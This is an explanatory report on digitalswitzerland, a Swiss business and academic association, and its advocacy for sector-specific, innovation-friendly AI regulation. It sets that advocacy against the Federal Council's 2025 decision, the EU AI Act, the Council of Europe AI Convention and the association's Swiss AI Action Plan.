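# digitalswitzerland and its advocacy for innovation-friendly AI regulation in Switzerland

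## What is digitalswitzerland, and what did Switzerland have to decide about AI?

digitalswitzerland is a Swiss association of companies, universities, public authorities and other organisations that promotes digitalisation in business, government and daily life. It also speaks for its members in federal politics. On artificial intelligence (AI) it wants Switzerland to make targeted changes to existing laws and to rely on voluntary promises by industry, instead of passing a general AI law like the one the European Union adopted in 2024.

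Switzerland has no overarching AI law. In February 2025 the Federal Council, the country's seven-member national government, chose to join an international treaty on AI and, where possible, to put the necessary rules into laws governing particular fields. Officials are still drafting the bill.

### The association

Marc Walder, chief executive of the media group Ringier, founded digitalswitzerland in 2015 with a committee of 15 members. It was founded at that year's World Economic Forum meeting in Davos, according to Interoperable Europe's *Major support boost for Swiss parliament's digital sustainability group* (2020). The organisation was first called DigitalZurich2025. According to digitalswitzerland's *Media* page, the founders initially wanted to make greater Zurich attractive to digital start-ups, companies and talent. In 2016 the organisation took its present name and a national remit.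 S-GE, the Swiss export promotion agency, reported at the time that it would expand into western Switzerland, the Basel region and Ticino, and planned an office at the technical university EPFL in Lausanne. Today digitalswitzerland lists only Zurich and Bern as staff locations.

The more important change for its political role came in October 2020, when it merged with ICTswitzerland, the umbrella association of the digital economy. Until then digitalswitzerland had mostly run public events and start-up programmes, and the merger was meant to give it more political weight as well. The copy of the commercial register at graph.swiss' *digitalswitzerland* lists the merged body as an association based in Zurich, registered in January 2021. The association calls itself an "independent voice", but its statutes commit it to positioning Switzerland as a leading international location for digitalisation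 and innovation, and to persuading political and business decision-makers and the public to recognise, promote and use digital technology.

Andreas Meyer, who ran the Swiss Federal Railways until 2020, has been president of digitalswitzerland since 29 May 2024. Franziska Barmettler, an economist who had worked for the trade association swisscleantech and the retailers Migros and IKEA, became chief executive on 1 November 2024. They succeeded Sascha Zahnd and Stefan Metzger, who had led the organisation through the merger, according to digitalswitzerland (2024). Walder is still on the board, and Marcel Dobler is also a member. As a member of parliament, Dobler asked the Federal Council in 2023 to clarify the legal situation of AI.

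Only organisations can join digitalswitzerland. Its *Become a member* page lists global corporations, small and medium-sized firms, universities, cantons and public authorities, and the association offers all of them a say in its political agenda. Some of its members are therefore part of the state whose rules it tries to influence.

In its review of 2022, digitalswitzerland reported a community of more than 200, while in May 2026 digitalswitzerland (2026) put the figure at over 130. Part of the difference probably comes from how the figures were counted. The older one combined members of the association, who could take part in political projects, with partners of a separate foundation, which began work in 2022. digitalswitzerland's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the foundation as a forum for neutral debate, with partners from academia, public bodies and non-profit organisations. The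 two bodies merged in 2024, according to the *annual report 2024*, and the newer figure refers simply to members.

However, the change in counting is unlikely to explain the whole fall. An undated digitalswitzerland web page, which seems to come from the years in between, lists 170+ members and partners together, so the total had apparently already shrunk when counted the old way. The association's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 give no reason for the fall. For comparison, it had more than 90 members when the business school IMD (2018) joined, and 150 organisations in 2020.

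digitalswitzerland publishes even less about its finances. Members pay an annual fee based on their type of organisation, size and revenue, with special rates for non-profits, but the association does not publish the scale. It also receives funding for particular activities. The bank UBS paid for a training programme, the canton of Lucerne provided seed funding for regional work, and companies including EY and Ringier supported the association's 2026 summit. In the *annual report 2025*, the leadership describes strict cost control, a "substantial financial contribution" to the campaign for a state electronic identity (e-ID), and a positive result for the year, but gives no sums. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what share of the budget comes from large technology companies, which would help them judge the association's position on AI rules.

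digitalswitzerland is also separate from the federal government's Digital Switzerland strategy, despite the similar name. The Federal Council adopts that strategy and picks its themes each year. For 2026 it chose digital sovereignty, the "digital host state" and the introduction of the e-ID (Federal Chancellery, *Federal Council adopts Digital Switzerland Strategy 2026*, 2025). The strategy has its own advisory board, whose participants change. According to the Swiss Federal Administration, the board meets several times a year under a member of the Federal Council or the Federal Chancellor. However, the government once had digitalswitzerland coordinate an advisory board on digital transformation, and Meyer did that job for about three years.

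### Two foreign models

For some years the federal government saw little need for AI legislation. In 2019 an interdepartmental working group concluded that existing law was sufficient in principle, although it wanted clarification in certain areas. Then generative AI reached the general public, and Switzerland had to take into account two international texts that were being developed.

The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to fundamental rights, health and safety, and the duties grow with the risk. OFCOM's *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025), the review by the Federal Office of Communications on which the Swiss decision rests, describes four levels:

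- Systems with an unacceptable risk, such as those that classify people by their social behaviour, may not enter the EU market, with some exceptions.
- High-risk systems may enter it only once the provider has met strict obligations, including risk assessment, good data quality and detailed documentation.
- Limited-risk systems carry duties of transparency.
- Systems with minimal or no risk carry no obligations, though firms may adopt voluntary codes.

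Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can handle many different tasks, from writing text to processing images.

Switzerland is not an EU member, so the EU AI Act does not apply on its territory, but the Act can still bind Swiss firms. A Zurich company has to comply if it puts an AI system on the market in Munich. A company that runs its system entirely in Switzerland also has to comply if a client uses the results in the EU. The same applies if an EU customer commissions a Swiss company for a service connected with a high-risk system. EU legislators wrote the law this way to stop developers from avoiding it by moving abroad.

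The EU AI Act also complicates exports for Swiss manufacturers. Switzerland and the EU have an agreement on mutual recognition of conformity assessments, the checks a product must pass before sale. It covers about two thirds of their trade in industrial products by value, and lets a Swiss body test a machine or a lift once for both markets. But it does not cover the AI Act's requirements, which affect 12 of the agreement's 20 product sectors, including machinery, toys, medical devices and motor vehicles. When OFCOM wrote in early 2025, the EU was due to apply its high-risk rules to these products from August 2027. A Swiss maker of an affected product would then need a second assessment by a body in the EU and an authorised representative there.

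Copying the EU AI Act would help Swiss suppliers sell in the EU, but the EU would also have to agree to recognise the Swiss rules. It declined to do this for medical devices. Switzerland had adopted rules equivalent to the EU's new regulation on them, but the EU would not update the recognition agreement because talks on wider institutional questions had stalled. Swiss suppliers lost their easy access to the EU market in 2021.

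The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and includes Switzerland, adopted the AI Convention on 17 May 2024, after 57 countries negotiated it under a Swiss chair. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. Unlike the EU AI Act, which is largely product law and places duties directly on companies, the convention binds states, and only those that ratify it. They must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law from a system's design to its retirement. The treaty sets out principles such as transparency, accountability, non-discrimination and privacy. It also calls for legal remedies for the people affected, procedural safeguards, effective oversight, and a way to assess risks and harmful effects.

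States can largely choose how to do this, whether through laws, administrative measures or other means, and can adjust those measures to how severe and how likely a harm is. The AI Convention requires states only to consider whether to impose bans or moratoria on some uses of AI, and bans none itself. It does not cover national defence or most research and development, and states may decide whether to apply it to national security.

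The treaty's treatment of private companies matters most to digitalswitzerland's members. Its provisions apply directly to public authorities. For companies, each state must address the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose and declare how it intends to do so. The Federal Office of Justice, which analysed the treaty for the review, thought this left considerable leeway, but that private-sector self-regulation without any government measures would probably not be enough. A purely voluntary Swiss system therefore looks incompatible with ratification, and the debate since then has been about how much law to combine with voluntary measures.

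### From the review to the decision

On 22 November 2023 the Federal Council ordered a review of approaches to AI regulation, due by the end of 2024. The approaches had to be compatible with the EU AI Act and the AI Convention. OFCOM and the foreign ministry led the work and heard from business, researchers and civil society. They also looked at 20 other countries and found no dominant model as of autumn 2024. Britain and Israel, for instance, preferred sector-based regulation, while Brazil, Canada and South Korea were working on cross-sector laws.

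The review offered three approaches, each going further than the one before:

1. Carry on as before. Each field would keep adjusting its own law where necessary, and the Federal Council would propose no general AI rules and ratify nothing.
2. Ratify the AI Convention. In a minimum version the state would have heavier duties than private actors; in a more extensive version the two would have similar duties.
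3. Ratify the AI Convention and also adopt product rules in line with the EU AI Act. This could ease exports to the EU, at the price of a high level of regulation in Switzerland.

The Federal Council's decision of 12 February 2025 corresponds to the second approach. Switzerland would ratify the AI Convention and keep the necessary changes to Swiss law as sector-specific as possible. General rules would cover only key areas that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection. The Federal Council's press release, *AI regulation* (2025), states that work on rules for fields such as healthcare and transport will continue. The government aims to strengthen Switzerland as a place for innovation, safeguard fundamental rights (including economic freedom), and increase public trust in AI.

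These aims can conflict, and the decision did not rank them. OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which later summarized the decision, does not specify whether the second approach would take its minimum or more extensive version. The minimum version would be aimed mainly at public authorities, while the more extensive one would also substantially regulate companies.

Switzerland signed the AI Convention on 27 March 2025. Since then, the Federal Office of Justice has been drafting the binding rules with OFCOM and the foreign ministry. These rules will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. OFCOM is coordinating the non-binding measures: talks with individual sectors, guidelines, industry standards and self-commitments (voluntary promises by a company or an industry to follow stated rules).

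Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reports that the Federal Council took note of an interim report on this work on 28 October 2026. OFCOM published two documents, both belonging to the non-binding strand. One, based on a survey of all federal agencies, lists current and planned AI measures in fields such as transport, energy, health and the media. The other is a guide for associations and companies that want to write a voluntary AI code. It contains ready-made passages at three levels of detail and suggests a procedure for drawing up the code. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) repeats the official description of the guide as a toolbox, and no firm has to use it. An association that favours self-commitments now has an official template for them, several months before the draft law is due to be shown outside government.

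### What has to happen before ratification

As of December 2026, Switzerland has signed the AI Convention but not ratified it, so the treaty does not yet bind the country. The original instruction, still on the Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence* page, was to send the bill out for consultation by the end of 2026. OFCOM now expects this in spring 2027 and gives no dates for later steps.

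During the formal consultation, cantons, parties, associations and anyone else can comment on a draft. The cantons have a particular interest because they would have to carry out the AI Convention within their own areas of responsibility. The Federal Council then revises the text and submits it to parliament, where both chambers must approve the treaty and the changes to the law. Opponents then have 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures and force a popular vote. The Federal Council can ratify the treaty only if there is no referendum or if voters approve it.

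Swiss voters can reject a digital law, as they did with the first e-ID law in 2021. In September 2025 they accepted its successor, which digitalswitzerland had campaigned for, with 50.4 per cent of the vote.

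## What AI rules does digitalswitzerland ask for?

digitalswitzerland set out its position in most detail in *Switzerland in the Age of AI Applications* (Federer, Ritscher and colleagues, 2023), a discussion paper published on 22 August 2023, three months before the Federal Council ordered its review. The paper argues that Switzerland should adapt its existing laws to AI instead of writing a new law. It also calls for an outright ban on some uses of AI, a position the association's later statements rarely reflect.

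Seven people wrote the paper, but only two worked for digitalswitzerland: a senior project manager for public affairs and an intern. Two came from economiesuisse, the Swiss business federation, and two from EY's public-sector consulting arm. The seventh, Ladina Caduff, was director of corporate affairs at Microsoft. So three of the seven worked for companies that sell AI systems or advice. The group consulted a law professor from the University of St. Gallen and an official from the canton of Zurich's economic affairs office, but none of the seven came from a consumer or civil-rights organisation.

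A working group drafted the text between April and August 2023, after the association's Public Affairs Committee had chosen its priorities for the year. The group called the result "an attempt to map" developments and principles. digitalswitzerland published it, thanked the committee for its support and had it translated into English that November. The text is the best evidence of what the association thought at the time, though it is not a resolution of the members, who could reasonably say they never voted on it.

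### Adapting existing law

The working group started from the view that AI develops unpredictably and affects each sector differently, so it asked for rules that are flexible, technology-neutral and based on principles. A technology-neutral rule against discrimination in lending, for example, applies to a bank whether a clerk or a program rejects the customer. Under a principles-based rule, a firm has to achieve a result, such as decisions that customers can understand, but can choose the method. The group named transparency, fairness, security and accountability as the principles.

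The group also wanted a precise definition of AI, broad enough to cover the various AI systems but narrow enough to exclude other software, so that companies would know whether the rules applied to them. This fits poorly with technological neutrality, because a rule that applies regardless of technology doesn't need to define AI. The group did not say how many AI-specific rules it expected.

Its model was how Switzerland regulated distributed ledger technology (DLT), in which many computers keep a shared record without a central administrator. Blockchains, the basis of cryptocurrencies, are the best-known kind. Parliament amended ten federal laws in civil and financial market law instead of creating a separate legal code for DLT, and the changes took full effect in 2021.

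These amendments filled identifiable gaps in the law. Parties can now create and transfer securities on a ledger with legal effect, without a paper certificate or a written assignment. If a firm that stores cryptoassets goes bankrupt, the owners can, under certain conditions, get them back before the creditors are paid. Parliament also created a licence for trading venues for ledger-based securities. That licence covers only one technology, so even the precedent the group chose was not fully technology-neutral.

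Federer and colleagues credited the amendments with making Switzerland's flourishing DLT industry possible, but gave no evidence beyond the industry's existence. Zug had a cluster of blockchain firms years before the law changed, so legal certainty cannot explain why those firms came, though it may well have helped them stay and grow.

Part of the method carries over to AI. The legal analysis behind OFCOM's review went through Swiss law in much the same way and found that existing rules would already allow the country to adopt part of the AI Convention. Additions seemed necessary to make AI systems more transparent, assess their effects on fundamental rights and ensure that someone checks them. In the other selected areas of law, existing rules could in principle answer the questions AI raised. A short list of gaps, with most of the law left alone, is more or less what the working group would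 have hoped for.

However, the gaps in DLT law were in two fields, whereas AI is used everywhere. In a second analysis for the review, OFCOM compared sectors and found similar challenges across them: decisions that nobody can trace or explain, data protection, and discrimination. A patient, a job applicant and a borrower may all need to know why a program ranked them as it did. Parliament could add a right to that explanation to health, employment and banking law separately, but it would have to keep three versions consistent, and people in any field it overlooked would have no such right. The same analysis also gives some support to sector-based rules, since the weight of each problem varies by sector.

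Following the DLT precedent does not require a choice between sector-specific and general rules. A package of amendments can include changes to a law that applies in every sector, such as the data protection act, and the Federal Council planned for general rules of this kind in its 2025 decision. The precedent supports a particular form of legislation, but it offers little guidance on the more contested question of how much regulation should apply in every sector.

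Blockchain firms had good reason to point out gaps in the law, because the DLT amendments would give their products a secure legal basis. Many gaps in the law on AI, by contrast, affect people who never chose to use the system, such as a rejected loan applicant. Companies have less reason to report those gaps, and a group made up of business associations, a consultancy and a software company is not well placed to find them.

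### How strict the rules should be

The working group did not want to treat all AI lightly. It sorted applications into four groups, with heavier rules for each:

| Kind of AI | Examples in the paper | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Most AI | Handling of online orders | Selective changes to existing laws, if any |
| Generative AI, and systems with signs of artificial general intelligence | None | Precautionary principle |
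| Uses with significant economic or social consequences | Credit checks, tools for law enforcement | Strict regulation |
| Uses that gravely undermine privacy, decide autonomously on life and death, or risk social discord | Widespread biometric surveillance in public spaces, AI-controlled weapons or medical tools, social scoring | Ban |

Social scoring means rating people's trustworthiness by their behaviour or character when the rating puts them at an unjustified disadvantage. The group took this definition from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act. In a footnote, it also credited the whole scale to the EU's risk-based approach.

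In 2023 the group rejected a separate law of the EU's type, but it adopted the EU's idea of sorting AI by risk and accepted bans on the highest-risk uses, so "light-touch" describes its position poorly. Its wording on medicine was even stricter than the EU AI Act, which allows AI in medical devices if the maker meets the high-risk obligations. The group would prohibit medical tools that decide autonomously on life and death. Taken literally, this could cover an implanted defibrillator that used AI to decide when to give a shock, a ban few patients would want. The group probably meant something else, but it did not say what.

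The bans the association's paper asked for also go further than anything the government has announced, including the decision the association later praised. The AI Convention contains no bans, and a member of parliament asked the Federal Council whether it really saw no need to prohibit applications such as social scoring, according to datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*. OFCOM's summary of the planned draft law does not mention bans either.

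It is also hard to reconcile with the position of economiesuisse, which supplied two of the seven authors. The federation's current paper, *KI in der Schweiz* (2026), rejects any AI-specific legislation, especially EU-style regulation. Parliament could follow both papers on social scoring by banning the practice whether or not it involves AI. It is harder to see how Parliament could follow both on generative AI, which is AI by definition.

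The second row is the weakest part of the scale. Under the precautionary principle, authorities act against a serious possible harm before they have firm proof of it. For a chatbot, this might mean anything from a warning label to a ban on sale until the maker shows it is safe, and the group did not specify which. It also described artificial general intelligence as AI that could develop intelligence *and consciousness* comparable to a human's. Regulators have no agreed test for consciousness, so they could not apply the category as written.

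This part also became outdated quickly. In 2023, digitalswitzerland wrote that most AI on the market was not generative. Generative AI has since become ordinary office software, and a precautionary rule for all of it would now affect a large share of the association's own members.

The group named no supervisory authority or penalties at any level, and it proposed no remedy for someone wrongly refused a loan. Its "strictly regulated" could therefore mean prior approval by an authority, or only a duty to tell customers that a program assessed them. Readers have to guess which, though this affects how demanding the association's 2023 position was more than the labels do.

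### Sandboxes and "AI champions"

Where the group was unsure what rules AI would need, it wanted Switzerland to experiment through regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where firms test new applications with guidance from authorities. The sandboxes would reveal risks before a product reached the public and show officials which rules cause problems in practice.

The canton of Zurich already had a sandbox. Its *Innovation Sandbox for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a test environment in which the administration and participating organisations work together on regulatory questions and open up new sources of data. The working group's example from it was Parquery, a spin-off of the technical university ETH Zurich that uses public cameras to find free parking spaces. Parquery avoids the privacy problem by collecting only images that reveal whether a space is free, instead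 of sharp video showing faces and number plates.

Parquery is well engineered, but it is an easy case. A lender checking someone's credit needs personal data because the decision depends on it. Sandboxes would be more useful to legislators if they took on cases like this, where clever design cannot remove the conflict.

The group wanted several cantons to run sandboxes, competing with and learning from one another, and a national platform to coordinate them. It also wanted the cases recorded systematically, which only Zurich did in 2023. The group admitted that this would take political will and more people who understand both AI and its regulation.

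Zurich's experience since then is encouraging, though the canton is reporting on its own programme. The sandbox's first phase, from 2022 to 2024, focused on computer vision. The second dealt mainly with generative AI, included two healthcare projects and helped robotics companies enter the EU market. The canton's *Build & Share* concludes that the sandbox reduces regulatory uncertainty and that its results informed the introduction of sandboxes at national level.

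The EU AI Act also obliges every member state to establish at least one sandbox, so sandboxes do not set the Swiss approach apart from the EU's. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that sandboxes are common worldwide in financial technology, but that AI is a new setting for them because its range of risks is so broad. The article names three challenges, which are the capacity of the authorities, coordination between them, and making the sandbox attractive to providers. The working group's national platform would address coordination and, if well funded, perhaps capacity.

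The proposal for "AI champions" concerns political leadership more than rules. Members of the Federal Council, or the Federal Chancellery, would explain the benefits of AI, respond to fears and promote its use in their own departments. The group thought this approach had helped with distributed ledger technology (DLT). An IMD report on a workshop with digitalswitzerland experts repeats the request and the comparison with DLT. The group also suggested an "AI Call for Switzerland", in which business, researchers, politicians and civil society would agree on principles for responsible AI.

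A champion in this sense is an advocate, but the same ministers would also have to propose the strict rules and the bans. The group did not discuss whether one person can do both jobs well. Federal Councillor Albert Rösti, whose department includes OFCOM, now comes close to the role. At the association's forum in September 2026, he said the most important aim of the 2027 AI summit in Geneva was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026).

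### Statements since the Federal Council's decision

The association reacted to the decision of February 2025 within a day, praising a balanced path that regulates AI responsibly without hindering innovation. Moneycab published the reaction on 13 February under a headline that added a complaint that the Federal Council had set good guardrails but was taking its time putting them into practice. Although the association wants few rules, this complaint is consistent with the 2023 paper, which stressed legal certainty for companies. Firms cannot plan for new duties until they know what those duties are. The timetable has slipped further since then.

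In the same week, the association's spokesperson, Ottavia Masserini, was more positive. Masserini told Swissinfo in *Can Switzerland steer a safe course to AI innovation?* that the approach struck the right balance, and that its emphasis on "self-regulation and minimal bureaucracy" would spare companies unnecessary constraints. The association chose to highlight this part of the decision, which also promised binding law, though a short press quotation cannot cover everything.

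Both of these are official positions, but the conclusions of a 2025 event are harder to classify. digitalswitzerland and ETH Zurich invited 70 people from business, science and government to discuss how Switzerland should govern AI. The speakers included Gabriele Mazzini, lead author of the EU AI Act, and Andrin Eichin of the federal administration. Caduff of Microsoft, a co-author of the 2023 paper, sat on the panel with Anne-Sophie Morand of the telecoms company Swisscom and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich.

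Afterwards digitalswitzerland published a list of "Conclusions". According to the list, Switzerland should build on existing laws under the motto "less is more", and should regulate how a technology is used rather than the technology itself. For example, facial recognition software can unlock a phone or identify a protester in a crowd, and under this approach the law would regulate the second use but not the software. The government's plan is on the right track, according to the list.

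These points are the association's summary of a discussion. It did not attribute them to any speaker or report that the participants agreed on them, so Mazzini and the federal administration might not share them. The association did think them worth passing on, though, and most of them match its official statements.

Two of the points are in tension. Digitalswitzerland praises the Swiss approach as sector-specific, but it also recommends combining cross-sector regulation with non-binding principles, standards and processes. It most likely means the Federal Council's own compromise between sector-specific and cross-sector rules. If so, the association doesn't object in principle to rules that apply to every sector, and its disagreement with supporters of a broader law is partly one of degree.

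The preference for regulating uses also departs from one part of the 2023 paper, in which the working group wanted special caution for all generative AI. Unlike credit checks and biometric surveillance, generative AI is a type of technology rather than a use. Applying the later principle strictly would mean dropping that category and considering each chatbot's purpose.

digitalswitzerland's more recent statements take broadly the same position. The slides for its *AI Action Plan* (2025) call for governance that is "principle based, agile and pragmatic", though they describe the plan as a contribution to discussion, prepared with OFCOM and the consultancy Accenture. In May 2026 digitalswitzerland asked for a lean regulatory approach that protects fundamental rights, supplemented by voluntary commitments from industry. The finished plan still includes sandboxes, as national test environments,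 according to the consultancy Martel Innovate's *Switzerland’s AI Roadmap*.

The main addition in the 2025 slides is a proposal for self-commitments for individual sectors, such as the media. The 2023 paper does not use the term, and its closest idea was the AI Call for Switzerland, which would have included civil society. A sector's own code can be quicker to write and easier to change than a law, but the companies that write it also decide how much to promise.

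The 2023 paper also covers bans, the precautionary principle and the DLT model. None of these appear in the spokesperson's remarks, the ETH Zurich conclusions, the May 2026 announcement or digitalswitzerland's current AI page, which focuses on the action plan and on making data easier to share.

The association may still hold these positions. The paper is still on its website, and recent statements may have left them out because press statements and web pages are short and the government's decision had moved the debate on to other matters. But the association's leadership has changed since 2023, and it has said nothing recently that commits it to defending a ban on social scoring or mass biometric surveillance if one came up in the consultation.

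## How does digitalswitzerland try to shape policy, and has it succeeded?

digitalswitzerland comments on bills, brings ministers and company heads together at its own events, and runs joint projects with the federal administration. On AI it has relied mostly on the events and the joint projects. The largest of these is the Swiss AI Action Plan, a programme of 23 actions that the association presented in May 2026. Its access to the people who make Swiss AI policy is well documented, but its effect on their decisions is much harder to show.

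### Letters, working groups and events

digitalswitzerland's *Political Statements* lists about 50 items from February 2021 to September 2025. Most are responses to consultations or letters to members of parliament, on subjects such as the e-ID, health data and cybersecurity. None deals with the regulation of AI. The closest is a statement of May 2024 on a motion for a sovereign digital infrastructure "in the age of artificial intelligence". There is a simple reason for the gap: the government has not yet held a consultation on an AI bill, so the association had no draft to answer.

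Members can do more detailed work in groups. The AI working group prepared the action plan, and a cybersecurity committee has links to the National Cyber Security Centre, the responsible federal office. In January 2026 the committee's president, Thomas Holderegger, and the centre's director, Florian Schütz, opened an event in Davos that the centre co-hosted.

For its political work, the association holds a day of events in Davos each January, a summit called the Digital Gipfel each May, and a forum in Bern each autumn. About 200 people attended the 2026 summit, and slightly more came to the forum, which digitalswitzerland (2026) describes as invitation-only.

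digitalswitzerland's *From AI Potential to Public Value* (2026) gives a good idea of who meets whom. Andreas Meyer, the association's president, moderated a lunch on AI governance in Davos. Alain Berset, secretary general of the Council of Europe, presented the AI Convention, and OFCOM's director, Bernard Maissen, explained the Swiss combination of targeted law and voluntary codes. Ladina Heimgartner, who runs Ringier's Swiss media business, spoke for the private sector and argued that companies and regulators should develop the rules together. The other named speakers were a professor from ETH Zurich and Estonia's economy minister. Nobody on the list represented consumers or people affected by AI decisions.

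At a breakfast the same day, Google's Swiss country director helped present a study that Implement Consulting Group had produced for digitalswitzerland and Google. The study estimated that AI in Swiss research and development could be worth 15 billion francs a year, which Martel Innovate later called the headline figure behind the action plan. Google sells the kind of service that would realise this potential, so the estimate needs further scrutiny. One of the study's presenters warned that the gains would not come automatically.

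### How the action plan came about

The AI working group held its first workshops in February and April 2025, and the association presented the project at its May summit on the Bürgenstock, a mountain resort near Lucerne. In *Shaping Switzerland's AI Future* (2025), digitalswitzerland argued that Switzerland, unlike many other countries, had no strategy for what it wanted to achieve with AI. The country had flagship projects such as the Alps supercomputer, but nobody was setting priorities across them.

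According to the slides, Federal Councillor Rösti encouraged the plan, which the association worked on with OFCOM and Accenture. digitalswitzerland's *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva* (2026) dates this encouragement to a forum in November 2025. However, the association's other pages place that forum in October, and the slides had already credited Rösti in May. His support therefore came early, but the published accounts do not show whether he prompted the project or backed one the association had already begun.

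The accounts of the plan are also vague about who did what. digitalswitzerland says that it is "spearheading" the plan with support from federal authorities, while Digital4Planet's *The Swiss AI Action Plan and Digital Sustainability* calls the association and the federal administration co-creators. A workshop was held on Accenture's premises and its Swiss head gave a speech in Davos, but the company's role is otherwise unclear. None of these accounts separates OFCOM's contribution from the association's, which matters because an action proposed by OFCOM would not show whether lobbying had worked.

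After group sessions at the October 2025 forum, the association opened an online platform for comments. digitalswitzerland invited people from business, science, the administration and civil society to take part in two rounds:

- From 1 December 2025, participants discussed preliminary fields of action.
- From 20 January 2026, they discussed a "Zero Draft", with detailed actions and how to carry them out.

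The association called this a public consultation, but it was not one in the Swiss legal sense. Participants had to apply for access to a platform that the association ran. The invitation encouraged direct criticism of the drafts but did not explain how the association would choose between conflicting comments. digitalswitzerland says broad participation makes the plan the first of its kind in the world, but gives no participation figures with that claim.

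The association presented the result in Andermatt on 26 and 27 May 2026. The invitation had promised a "First Draft" by then, and digitalswitzerland announced a "first version", prepared "in close coordination" with OFCOM, which it would keep developing. The 23 actions fall into five areas:

- **Education:** a national campaign, starting in 2027, to train one million people in the responsible use of AI, as well as help for teachers and smaller firms.
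- **Research:** wider use of Swiss models such as Apertus, an open language model from the country's technical universities, and a proposed international research centre known as a "CERN for AI".
- **Infrastructure:** forecasts of computing and electricity demand, better conditions for building data centres, and procurement standards for public offices.
- **Data:** common standards and a legal framework for reusing data to train or run AI systems.
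- **Governance:** lean regulation and self-commitments.

digitalswitzerland wants few new rules on what AI developers build, but it supports some new legislation. In the area of data, its plan includes laws that would make more data available to those developers.

The plan is not a government programme. In February 2025, the Federal Council asked Rösti's department to plan the non-binding measures with three other departments, and OFCOM treats that implementation plan as a separate task.

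### The three governance actions

Martel Innovate gives the fullest description of the governance area, which has three actions. All three depend on somebody outside the association.

The first is a toolkit for self-commitments, a set of non-binding guidelines that associations and companies could use if they chose to write a code of practice for their industry. OFCOM's guide to voluntary AI codes, published in October 2026, closely fits this description.

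The second action would create national test environments that combine regulatory sandboxes with technical facilities. Authorities would have to set them up and supervise them, and firms could apply to use them. Martel Innovate writes that firms could experiment there "protected from legal liability", a phrase that needs explaining. Under the EU AI Act, a firm that follows the authorities' guidance in a sandbox in good faith is exempt from administrative fines but still liable for damage it causes to others. If the Swiss version also removed liability for damage, people harmed by an experiment could have to bear the losses themselves.

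The third action is a "digitalisation article" in the federal constitution. It would let the federal government set binding technical standards for digital public services, which cantons and communes now often organise differently. Parliament would have to approve it, and then a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. The article could make public data easier to use for AI, but it would not regulate AI.

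That leaves two actions on AI governance itself, one voluntary and one experimental. Neither Martel Innovate's account nor the association's own summary mentions the bans that the association's working group proposed in 2023. Martel Innovate quotes Rösti as saying, "We are focusing on smart, agile rules instead of bans". It also notes that the plan contains no binding commitments.

The association may have changed its mind about bans, or it may have left them out because it was working on a joint plan with officials under Rösti, who has ruled them out. Working with the administration lets digitalswitzerland present its views there, but it also discourages the association from asking for anything stricter than the administration wants.

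### Preparing for the Geneva summit

In February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris, Rösti proposed holding an AI summit in Switzerland. Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland* reports that he had Geneva in mind, possibly as early as 2026. A year after the proposal, Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the summit in 2027. OFCOM and the foreign ministry are organising it for 21 and 22 June at the Palexpo exhibition centre. OFCOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* lists Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, as the government's delegate.

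digitalswitzerland is an official partner. It is planning an event called "AI in Action" at CERN's visitor centre from 21 to 23 June, for companies and researchers who want to show what they do with AI. digitalswitzerland expects more than 10,000 people from the field to come to Geneva. Its claims about the summit itself go further. In February 2026 it announced that the action plan would be "the central contribution to the Summit from a Swiss perspective", and in digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* (2026) it says that partnership lets it contribute directly to shaping the event.

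The association's forum in Bern on 15 September 2026 was one of the official "Road to Geneva" events held to prepare for the summit. Explaining the summit's motto, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", Rösti said that business and research would mainly provide the innovation, and he linked the state's role to trust. According to Netzwoche, he also said that no country could answer the many open questions about AI regulation alone. digitalswitzerland presented its plans for the education campaign at the forum.

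digitalswitzerland's *IMD Ranking* page credits Rösti with advocating "pragmatic, innovation-friendly AI regulation" at the forum, which is very close to the association's own position. He had taken a similar position in July, when he welcomed international AI governance as long as it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). But the two sides do not agree on everything, and around the time of the forum the association warned that planned federal cuts to digital infrastructure threatened the country's digital sovereignty.

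Other groups have access to the same officials. In April 2026 the conference GenAI Zürich and the ICT4Peace Foundation held an invitation-only roundtable on the summit, with participants from civil society and industry. Two ambassadors, Thomas Schneider of OFCOM and Markus Reubi of the foreign ministry, helped moderate it. The organisers' paper, *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), then went to a meeting of the federal government's discussion platform on digital governance.

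Schurter (2026) reports in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* that National Council members from every parliamentary group want the summit to focus on the global risks of AI. Such a summit would be quite different from an investment showcase, and the association's partnership does not let it decide the focus.

### How well does the 2025 decision match its requests?

The obvious place to look for influence is the Federal Council's decision of February 2025. The association had published its requests eighteen months earlier, and they can be compared with what the government has announced:

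| Request in the 2023 paper | Government position | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt existing laws, with no separate AI law | Sector-specific changes where possible, general rules only in key areas affecting fundamental rights | Close |
| Regulate uses such as credit checks strictly | Rules planned on transparency, non-discrimination and supervision, with their strictness still open | Unclear |
| Create regulatory sandboxes in several cantons, with a national platform | A possibility that "could also be examined", in the review behind the decision | Weak |
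| Apply the precautionary principle to generative AI | No such rule announced | None |
| Ban social scoring and some other uses | No bans announced | None |

The association got only part of what it wanted. The government agreed with it on the most important point, the form of the legislation, but did not take up the paper's stricter proposals.

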